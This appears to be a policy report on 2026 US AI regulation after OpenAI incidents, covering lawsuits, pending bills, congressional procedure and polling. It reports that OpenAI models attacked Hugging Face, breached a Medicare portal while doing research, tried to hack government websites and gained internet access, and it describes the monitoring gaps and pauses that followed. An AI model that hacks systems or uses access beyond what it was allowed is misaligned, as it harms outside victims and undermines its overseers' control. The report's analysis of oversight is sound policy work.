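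The Hugging Face attack was only one of the reasons OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. On August 7, the company had concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki also spoke of preparing for similar development at other companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

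OpenAI also admitted that before the summer it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most important training runs. The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they should stop the activity if they can't.

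OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. At that rate, a developer that spent $500 million running models in tests would pay another $100 million to monitor them, and a rival that did not monitor would save that money. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example. It argued that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

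The tighter controls did not prevent another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the stricter controls that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

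The pauses are the best evidence so far that a company will accept real delay without a legal duty. OpenAI also kept the discretion to choose which work to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judge whether it had met them. It released Astra in September, less than six weeks after deciding that the model might have critical hacking ability. By November, METR was preparing to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which may be the one the company had held back in August.

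### What the White House and the agencies did

By early December, no federal agency appears to have fined OpenAI or restricted its models over the incidents. The White House responded mainly by bringing companies together. It obtained the Accord 70 days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack. The Super Intelligence Force and the December timetable followed.

The administration's existing review system screened outside customers before they got access to a model, so it did not address what the developer's own copies were doing. In late June, officials were vetting the first outside users of GPT-5.6. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running itself. The Medicare agent was also internal.

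CAISI had no power to inspect OpenAI's research systems or order repairs, and the hacking laws were a poor fit because nobody seems to have intended these attacks.

The Commerce Department did have one tool that could affect a lab's internal work, the export-control letter. A letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June would have disrupted OpenAI's internal research as well as its sales, because such a letter can cover a company's own foreign employees. It would have been a clumsy remedy, because excluding foreign staff does not make a test environment more secure. Still, it is awkward for the administration that it restricted Anthropic's models but did nothing comparable to OpenAI after OpenAI's models attacked another company.

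### The report California did not require

The Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported, presumably because nobody was hurt. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen below it for the same reason, even if it had happened in California.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047. He has a good case on incident reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the Hugging Face attack increased that risk, but it could not have relied on the absence of injuries.

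In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had a public-spirited reason to ask, but also an obvious interest, because it had already published its worst incident and a broader rule would make its competitors publish or report theirs.

### The lawsuits

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June, before anyone outside the company knew about the incidents. The suit, brought under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in federal court, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge found no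 "complete preemption", a rare doctrine in which federal law takes over a subject so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. The ruling did not address the merits of Florida's claims.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). His motion cited the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the activity on government websites, alongside claims about children's privacy. OpenAI replied that rules should apply to the whole industry, not to one company. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

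The request about minors is more conventional because it concerns a product sold in Florida. The other request would have a Florida judge supervise research that OpenAI does mostly in California. A consumer-protection law is a weak basis for that, since no Florida consumer bought the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail without a statutory definition.

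The next day a public interest law group sued in California state court. It accused OpenAI of failing to control hundreds of rogue agents it knew about, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". That principle is attractive, but the group may struggle to show that it has standing to sue. California's unfair competition law, a common basis for such suits, lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property.

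California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it on November 16. The 31-page complaint accuses the company of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight, misleading the public about it and creating a public nuisance (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent incident*). Bonta wants the court to change OpenAI's practices and impose penalties tied to the money it made from the riskiest parts of its business. OpenAI responded that he had singled it out for problems that other major developers share.

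A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. Under this centuries-old doctrine, a court can order the defendant to remove the danger, which goes further than the fines in SB 53. Most of the federal preemption proposals would probably not affect nuisance law, because it does not single out AI.

Public nuisance litigation is slow and hard to predict. California counties and cities sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000, partly on a nuisance theory, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson over opioids, but the state's highest court reversed the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California Attorney General Rob Bonta will have to show that an attack on one company's servers interfered with the rights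 of the public at large.

### What the pending bills would have required

Suppose the FRONTIER Act and Warner's AI Safety Board bill had both become law early enough for every duty to apply by June 2026, and that the agents ran on models large enough to qualify. The dates below are based on the 72-hour deadline in the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the ordinary 30-day deadline in Warner's bill. Both are counted from the latest day by which OpenAI evidently knew of each incident, so the true deadlines could have been earlier.

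| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | U.S. government websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew by | July 21 | August 12 | September 25 |
| What OpenAI did | Public statement on July 21 | Email to Services Australia on September 10 | Public statement on September 25 |
| SB 53 | No report due | Probably no report due | Probably no report due |
| FRONTIER Act | Report by July 24 | Report by August 15 | Report by September 28, if the failed hack counts as a loss of control |
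| Warner's bill, ordinary deadline | Report by August 20 | Report by September 11 | Report by October 25 |

For Hugging Face, neither bill would clearly have produced a faster warning. In the Medicare incident, the FRONTIER Act would have gotten a report to the Commerce Department about 26 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. OpenAI sent that email voluntarily, a day before the ordinary deadline that Warner's bill would have set.

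Even the faster report might not have helped Australia, because under the FRONTIER Act it would have been confidential and the Commerce Department would have had to decide whether to share the information. A duty to notify the victim would have been more useful than a shorter deadline for notifying the federal government. No deadline could have shortened the nearly eight weeks between the breach and OpenAI's record of it, because the reporting period starts only when a developer knows something has happened.

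OpenAI might also have disputed that it had to report at all. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control," so a lawyer could argue that the Medicare agent was doing its assigned research, though by bad means, and that staff could have shut it down at any time. Trahan's November revision would make this argument less useful by requiring reports of near misses, such as the failed attempt on the Education Department's site.

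Audits could have helped more than reports, because the gap in OpenAI's monitoring existed before any of the incidents. If OpenAI's framework never promised to monitor every run that used tools, a compliance auditor would have had nothing to object to. A licensed auditor could have called the monitoring inadequate, but only the November version of the FRONTIER Act would clearly let officials order a correction.

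The emergency power in the bill's July text would probably not have been used, since nothing public suggests that the Hugging Face attack came close to posing an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore stopped more of its own work than the Commerce Department could probably have ordered it to under the bill.

Warner's bill would have given officials earlier access to the models. OpenAI had released Astra by September 14, so the board would have had to receive it by July 31, a week before OpenAI concluded that the model might have critical hacking ability. The board might have reached that conclusion first, or at least checked it. But access to the model would not have let the board supervise OpenAI's experiments with it. To prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the board would have needed a security standard for test environments, in force by July and strict enough to rule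 out the weaknesses that OpenAI discovered only afterward.

### What the incidents cannot settle

Nearly all the detail about these incidents concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from the company's own disclosures. Several rival labs reported similar incidents after July. OpenAI may have had more failures than they did, or it may have searched harder and published more. Public incident counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, so ranking developers by them would be a mistake.

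The disclosures also created legal risk for OpenAI, since Florida's motion used the company's accounts of its own failures as evidence against it. Companies that saw this might well search less thoroughly for failures or write less down. Aviation regulators faced the same problem decades ago, and the United States now gives pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes some protection from penalties. An AI reporting law could similarly offer leniency to companies that find and report incidents, while penalizing those that hide them. Neither the voluntary system nor the lawsuits can do this on their own.

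A few months is also too short to compare the instruments fairly. Companies can pause a training run in a day and the White House can call a meeting in a week, but courts and legislatures take years. The lawsuits may yet change OpenAI's practices more than the Accord does, or a judge may dismiss them.

It is hard to know what a statute would have prevented. SB 53 was in force all summer, and OpenAI had published the safety framework it requires, yet the incidents still happened. This is weak evidence against disclosure laws, because nobody knows what would have happened without SB 53, and a rule with a broader definition and more frequent audits might have led OpenAI to close the monitoring gap in the spring. Such a rule might equally have led OpenAI to write a better framework but leave the same runs unmonitored.

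## Whether Congress should legislate now, and why it has not

Most arguments for waiting are objections to a rigid or sweeping law, and careful drafting can answer many of them. Congress has passed nothing for other reasons. Any one senator can block a quick vote, a contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, President Trump can veto whatever passes, and the two parties want different things in return for their support.

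### The case for acting now

Supporters of a federal statute argue that only a statute can bind every developer, fund an expert agency and punish violations. Funding is their strongest point, because only Congress can appropriate federal funds, and no state can pay federal experts to run classified tests of whether a model helps with a nuclear weapon. States can already bind and fine developers, and three have passed laws that do. A federal statute would also reach Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord.

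Supporters also worry about timing, because Congress often acts quickly after a disaster but does not always act well. It passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with a Senate vote of 98 to 1. The government later relied on one section of the law to collect the phone records of millions of Americans with no known link to terrorism, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015.

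Drug safety is a more encouraging example. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had been debating a food and drug bill since 1933, so legislators could add the requirement to an existing text. The AI bills of 2026 may likewise give legislators a text to work from, even if none of them passes soon. But an AI catastrophe could kill far more than 100 people, so Congress should not wait for one before it legislates.

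### What waiting is worth

Waiting can still be the right choice if Congress would write a much better law later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude law passed now would bring net benefits of $50 million a year. A better law would bring $350 million a year, but nobody will know enough to write it for two years. Over seven years, the possible results are:

- Congress waits, then passes the better law: 5 × $350 million = $1.75 billion.
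- Congress passes the crude law now and replaces it after two years: 2 × $50 million + 5 × $350 million = $1.85 billion.
- Congress passes the crude law now and never replaces it: 7 × $50 million = $350 million.
- Congress waits and then passes nothing: zero.

If Congress has a 50% chance of passing the better law after waiting, then waiting is worth $875 million on average, and acting now is better whenever the chance of later replacing the crude law exceeds 35%. That threshold would rise to 93% if Congress were certain to pass the better law after waiting, but such certainty is unrealistic.

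If Congress is equally likely to pass the better law whether it acts now or waits, acting now is always better, because the crude law does some good in the meantime. The chances may not be equal, since an existing law can reduce the pressure for a better one. If the chances are equal but the crude law has a net cost of $50 million a year instead of a benefit, waiting is always better. The choice therefore depends on whether a first law would do more good than harm and how easily officials could improve it.

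### Testing the arguments for waiting

One reason to expect harm from legislating now is that little is known about AI models. Nobody can yet measure reliably whether a model is deceiving its developer, so if Congress wrote a particular test into law, it might well choose the wrong one. This is a good objection to fixed technical standards but a weak one to requiring incident reports and disclosure. Officials know so little partly because developers have so few duties to tell them anything, so waiting two more years without requiring reports would not teach Congress much.

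Fixed rules also become outdated. A 1986 privacy law let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when few people stored messages for that long. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant, and in 2016 the House voted 419–0 to update the law, but the Senate never passed the bill. If Congress could not update a rule that no House member voted to keep, it may struggle to update a compute threshold that has wealthy defenders.

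Large companies might also shape a law to shut out smaller rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and design it for their own benefit, and Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) makes a similar charge in its title. In Verasight's July poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

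How much a law would hurt small rivals depends on its design. A licensing requirement could shut out a startup that has no lawyers in Washington. Most of the duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall only on companies that had already spent $1 billion on AI, so a large developer could hardly use them against a startup. The more likely danger is that big companies will persuade Congress to pass a weak law. But waiting does not keep these companies from writing the rules, since Mark Zuckerberg drafted the Accord.

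The argument about China has the most political support. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies could "self-police" and that with a moratorium on development "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His warning applies to the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders wants, but few of the other proposals would stop anyone from developing a model.

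Even a milder rule could reduce the American lead. If American companies had to wait 45 days before each release, as under Senator Mark Warner's bill, their lead in publicly available models would shrink by about six weeks in total, which is most of a two-month lead but a small part of a two-year one. A safety law could also protect the lead by making developers guard their model weights better, since a foreign government that steals the weights benefits from the research without having to do it. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, thinks the country can race China and still regulate frontier models as it does nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

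Trump argues that no new law is necessary. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Those powers can be severe, and Anthropic had to switch off two models in June because of them. But Congress wrote them for other purposes, and they depend heavily on the judgment of one president, whose term will end.

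Free-market scholars mostly fear government power more than the technology. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, attacks the most drastic bill before Congress. But Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also objected when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without a new law, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

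The June restrictions weaken the free-market case for waiting, because they show that the government can intervene heavily without an AI statute. A narrow statute limiting its power to do so might leave developers freer than they are now. After the election, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto gives Congress an opening for a light-touch law. So at least some libertarians now want to shape a statute as well as resist one.

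### Drafting a law that can change

Congress can leave technical details to an agency and require regular reviews. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on common air pollutants and review them every five years, so the limits can change with new research without another vote in Congress. An AI law could likewise have an agency set and regularly review what a safety framework must contain or which tests a model must undergo. Congress would have to state the delegation clearly, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of vague language.

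An agency that dislikes its task may do nothing. Congress has dealt with this before by writing a default rule into the statute. In 1984 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set conditions for disposing of hazardous waste on land, and provided that such disposal would become illegal if the agency missed its deadlines. This gave both the agency and the industry a reason to want the rules finished on time. An AI law could similarly apply a strict set of incident definitions until the Commerce Department issued its own.

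A compute threshold should be adjustable in both directions, whereas the FRONTIER Act's can only be raised. Congress could let officials lower the threshold after a public finding that smaller models pose a catastrophic risk, and add a revenue or spending test to exempt most startups. Covering only a few companies also limits the harm from a badly written duty.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date, force Congress to revisit the subject. Congress attached them to one major surveillance power and had to debate its renewal in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Sunset clauses can also end a law that most legislators want to keep. In March 2020, three other surveillance powers expired because the House, the Senate and Trump could not agree on terms for renewing them.

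An AI statute would be safer if the expiry date applied only to its override of state laws, leaving the federal duties in force. If Congress then failed to act, states would regain their authority and developers would still have to report incidents. That prospect would give the industry a strong reason to come back and negotiate, but also to oppose the clause in the first place.

A law that lets federal officials adjust its terms won't reassure people who think those officials will abuse any power over AI. This flexibility also makes a statute more like an executive order, because a president who controls the agency can loosen whatever the agency may change. The statute itself should therefore include the most important duties, such as reporting incidents and giving auditors access.

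### How one senator can stop a bill

The quickest way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and it passes unless any senator objects. Ted Cruz stopped Warner's AI Safety Board bill by objecting on September 29, and a single objection also stopped Senator John Kennedy's kill switch bill.

After an objection, the majority leader can still schedule the bill for debate, but that takes days of the Senate's time, which leaders seldom give to a bill that lacks the votes. Sponsors often expect an objection and ask for unanimous consent anyway, to draw attention to the bill and put an opponent on the record.

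A contested bill then needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so even a united party would have needed seven Democrats, and Republicans were divided. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Senator Amy Klobuchar on what he called the "right approach", while his deputy, John Barrasso, told Roll Call that he saw no solution close to a vote. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to regulate itself first, after which Congress could codify some of its rules. Senators said their party did not discuss the subject in depth at its policy lunch on September 15, a day after Trump's posts.

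Some Republicans did want a statute. Senator Josh Hawley was glad that the administration was informally doing some of the testing his bill would require, but wanted to "firm it up" so it would continue. He and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) but did not get one.

Trump's opposition affects bills long before they reach his desk, because overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. A Republican who supports a safety bill risks a quarrel with the president over a measure that will probably not become law, so continuing to negotiate is easier.

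### Committees with different agencies

The main bills would give the work to four different agencies, and a different Senate committee usually oversees each one:

| Proposal | Agency in charge | Senate committee that usually oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act; Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Commerce Department | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Warner's July bill | National Security Agency | Intelligence, with Armed Services |
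| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy and Natural Resources |
| House AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

The choice of agency partly decides which senators will control the subject for years, so committee leaders have a reason to resist a good bill that gives it to another committee. Members also disagree on principle. Rep. Lori Trahan wants the Commerce Department in charge because the public can see its work, unlike oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus". Warner's July bill would put oversight within that apparatus because the people who know most about hacking work there.

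Committee leaders also decide when bills are considered. Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, cancelled a session to amend and vote on AI legislation before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety, Stan reported. His talks with Thune and Klobuchar did not include Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

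### Why preemption is the price

A natural bargain would pair federal duties with an override of state laws, because each side wants one and fears the other. A developer that already complies with California's law gains little from a federal statute that only adds duties, but a lot from one that also frees it from future laws in 47 other states. Many Democrats and safety groups will give up state authority only for clearly stronger federal rules.

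A bill that moves toward one side therefore tends to lose support from the other. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law made it unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Trahan's November revision relaxed those limits but had not won over Rep. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner, by early December. Even if a deal covered only frontier safety, negotiators would still have to argue over every state law near the edge of that category.

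Each side also has some reason to hold out. Safety advocates can expect more states to pass laws if Congress does nothing, which increases the pressure on the industry. Companies can hope that the Justice Department's lawsuits will weaken those laws without their having to make concessions.

### What voters say they want

Voter opposition to regulation does not explain why Congress has not acted. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported mandatory safety standards. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported unease about AI's pace in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked likely voters to choose between opposing policies. A Fox News poll asked who should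 regulate AI.

| Poll | Sample and margin of error | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 24–27, 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
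| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults, ±2.8 points | Federal authority to block a risky system? | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 points | Required or voluntary review? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, ±3 points | Who should regulate AI? | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |

The Quinnipiac question is the most informative about regulation because it mentions a drawback, slower development. Many polls measure only whether people want safety, which nearly everybody does. But slower development may not seem like much of a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

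A majority favored oversight in all eight versions of the question that the AI Policy Institute tested, but support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. When the institute asked about banning a local data center, support for the ban was 57% if the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% if the alternative came with safeguards. The institute favors regulation and recruited its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, so its exact percentages deserve less weight than those from Quinnipiac or AP-NORC.

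Voters also have priorities that might conflict with safety rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so supporters and opponents of a bill can both cite the poll. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that it was unclear how people would rank safety against staying ahead of China.

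Party differences on AI are smaller than on most subjects. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarization striking and said a party might benefit if it could persuade voters that it had the right approach. Neither party has done so yet, and about four in ten adults in the poll trusted neither on AI.

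Voters can broadly agree that somebody should regulate AI and still disagree on who should do it and how. The Fox News result predates the incidents of 2026 and may be out of date, but it suggests why a senator can vote against a particular bill without fearing the 86%. A voter who wants independent standards may know nothing about Cruz's objection to Warner's bill, and may choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

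### What AI interests spent on the election

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 campaign. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife were also among the largest donors. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

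AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money went into primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records, found that the two super PAC networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate.

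That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for the House. Leading the Future, which disliked the act, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's somewhat higher count. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks became more cautious afterward. When Sledge counted, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race was $4.8 million, from two committees linked to Leading the Future, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost.

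These results do not show that AI money hurt the candidates who received it, because Republicans did badly in general. The money could also do harm that does not appear in election returns, since a legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might well decide not to sponsor the next safety bill. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough to repeat the attack on Bores twice. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

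### The November election

Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold 56 Senate seats, but their mandate on AI is unclear. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Yet Smith noted that AI was rarely the main issue in campaigns. The poll also grouped AI with data centers, and many voters probably had electricity bills in mind. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but this is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

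The change in leadership matters more for safety bills than the exit poll does. Johnson will lose control of the House schedule. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI. In the Senate, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, although Cruz can still object to requests for unanimous consent.

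On December 3 Chuck Schumer, who remained Democratic leader after his caucus's elections, announced a leadership team that includes several people with strong views on AI. The Senate Democratic Caucus's *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) lists Warner, Sanders and Brian Schatz. Schatz cosponsored Warner's AI Safety Board bill and will be the party's whip, responsible for counting and gathering votes.

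Senator Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, promised to move bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He was answering a letter from Senator Hickenlooper, who had asked both candidates for a "day-one plan". The letter also suggests that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes itself more capable without human direction (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

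### The proposed select committee

In his letter, Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee on AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan one in September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, without the House or the president, but a joint committee needs the House to agree.

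A select committee could employ specialists and question companies full time. Its powers would determine whether it could break the deadlock among the existing committees. Hickenlooper wrote that it would "complement" them, which suggests that they would keep their authority over legislation. The House tried that arrangement in 2007 with a select committee on global warming, which held hearings for four years but could not send a bill to the floor. Another committee wrote the main climate bill, which passed the House but not the Senate.

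The Senate's last special effort on AI is a further warning, because it produced no comprehensive law. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held a series of forums, mostly behind closed doors, which led to a policy roadmap in 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a policy group that objected to the closed meetings at the time, want public hearings in 2027. Public hearings would make it easier to see which companies asked for which clauses. Some private talks would still be necessary, since negotiators rarely make their best offers in public.

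### Routes open in 2027

| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | Trump's signature | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety bill | 60 to end debate | Required | Impose any of the duties in the current bills |
| Veto override | 67 if everyone votes, plus 290 in the House | Not required | The same |
| Annual defense bill | 60 to end debate | Required, but a veto is costly | Add testing or security rules to a bill that nearly always passes |
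| Annual spending bills | 60 to end debate | Required | Fund CAISI; stop agencies from spending money on particular tasks |
| Budget reconciliation | Simple majority | Required | Provide money, but not impose safety duties |
| Investigations | Usually a majority of a committee | Not required | Demand documents and question executives |

If all 56 Democrats supported a safety bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz have each sponsored or negotiated a bill that would give federal officials some power over frontier models. But they have backed different bills, and Cruz has already blocked one of Warner's. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans. Democrats could try to abolish the 60-vote rule, but this would gain them little on AI while Trump can veto the result.

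Investigations are the quickest way for Congress to learn more. A committee could demand the administration's unpublished framework for testing models, or the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report. The administration might resist in court, and senators would have to keep some material secret. Still, a few months of hearings could give Congress better information, which would answer part of the case for waiting.

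Congress could also use spending bills to stop the Justice Department from spending money on its task force against state AI laws. Since 2014 it has used them to stop the department from spending money to interfere with states' medical marijuana laws. Such a clause usually lasts only as long as the spending bill that contains it, so Congress would have to renew it every year.

The defense bill is the most promising way to pass actual safety duties. Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades, and a president who vetoes it can look careless about the armed forces. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits. Within ten days, the House voted 322–87 and the Senate 81–13 to override him, the only override of his first term.

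Many Republicans who voted against Trump then did so to protect the defense bill rather than a technology policy, and they might insist on removing an AI clause that endangered it. Committee leaders can also often keep provisions on subjects they oversee out of the bill. Testing by the National Security Agency or security rules for model weights would belong in a defense bill more naturally than a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress usually finishes the bill in December, so even if an AI clause were enacted, it would probably not bind developers before 2028.
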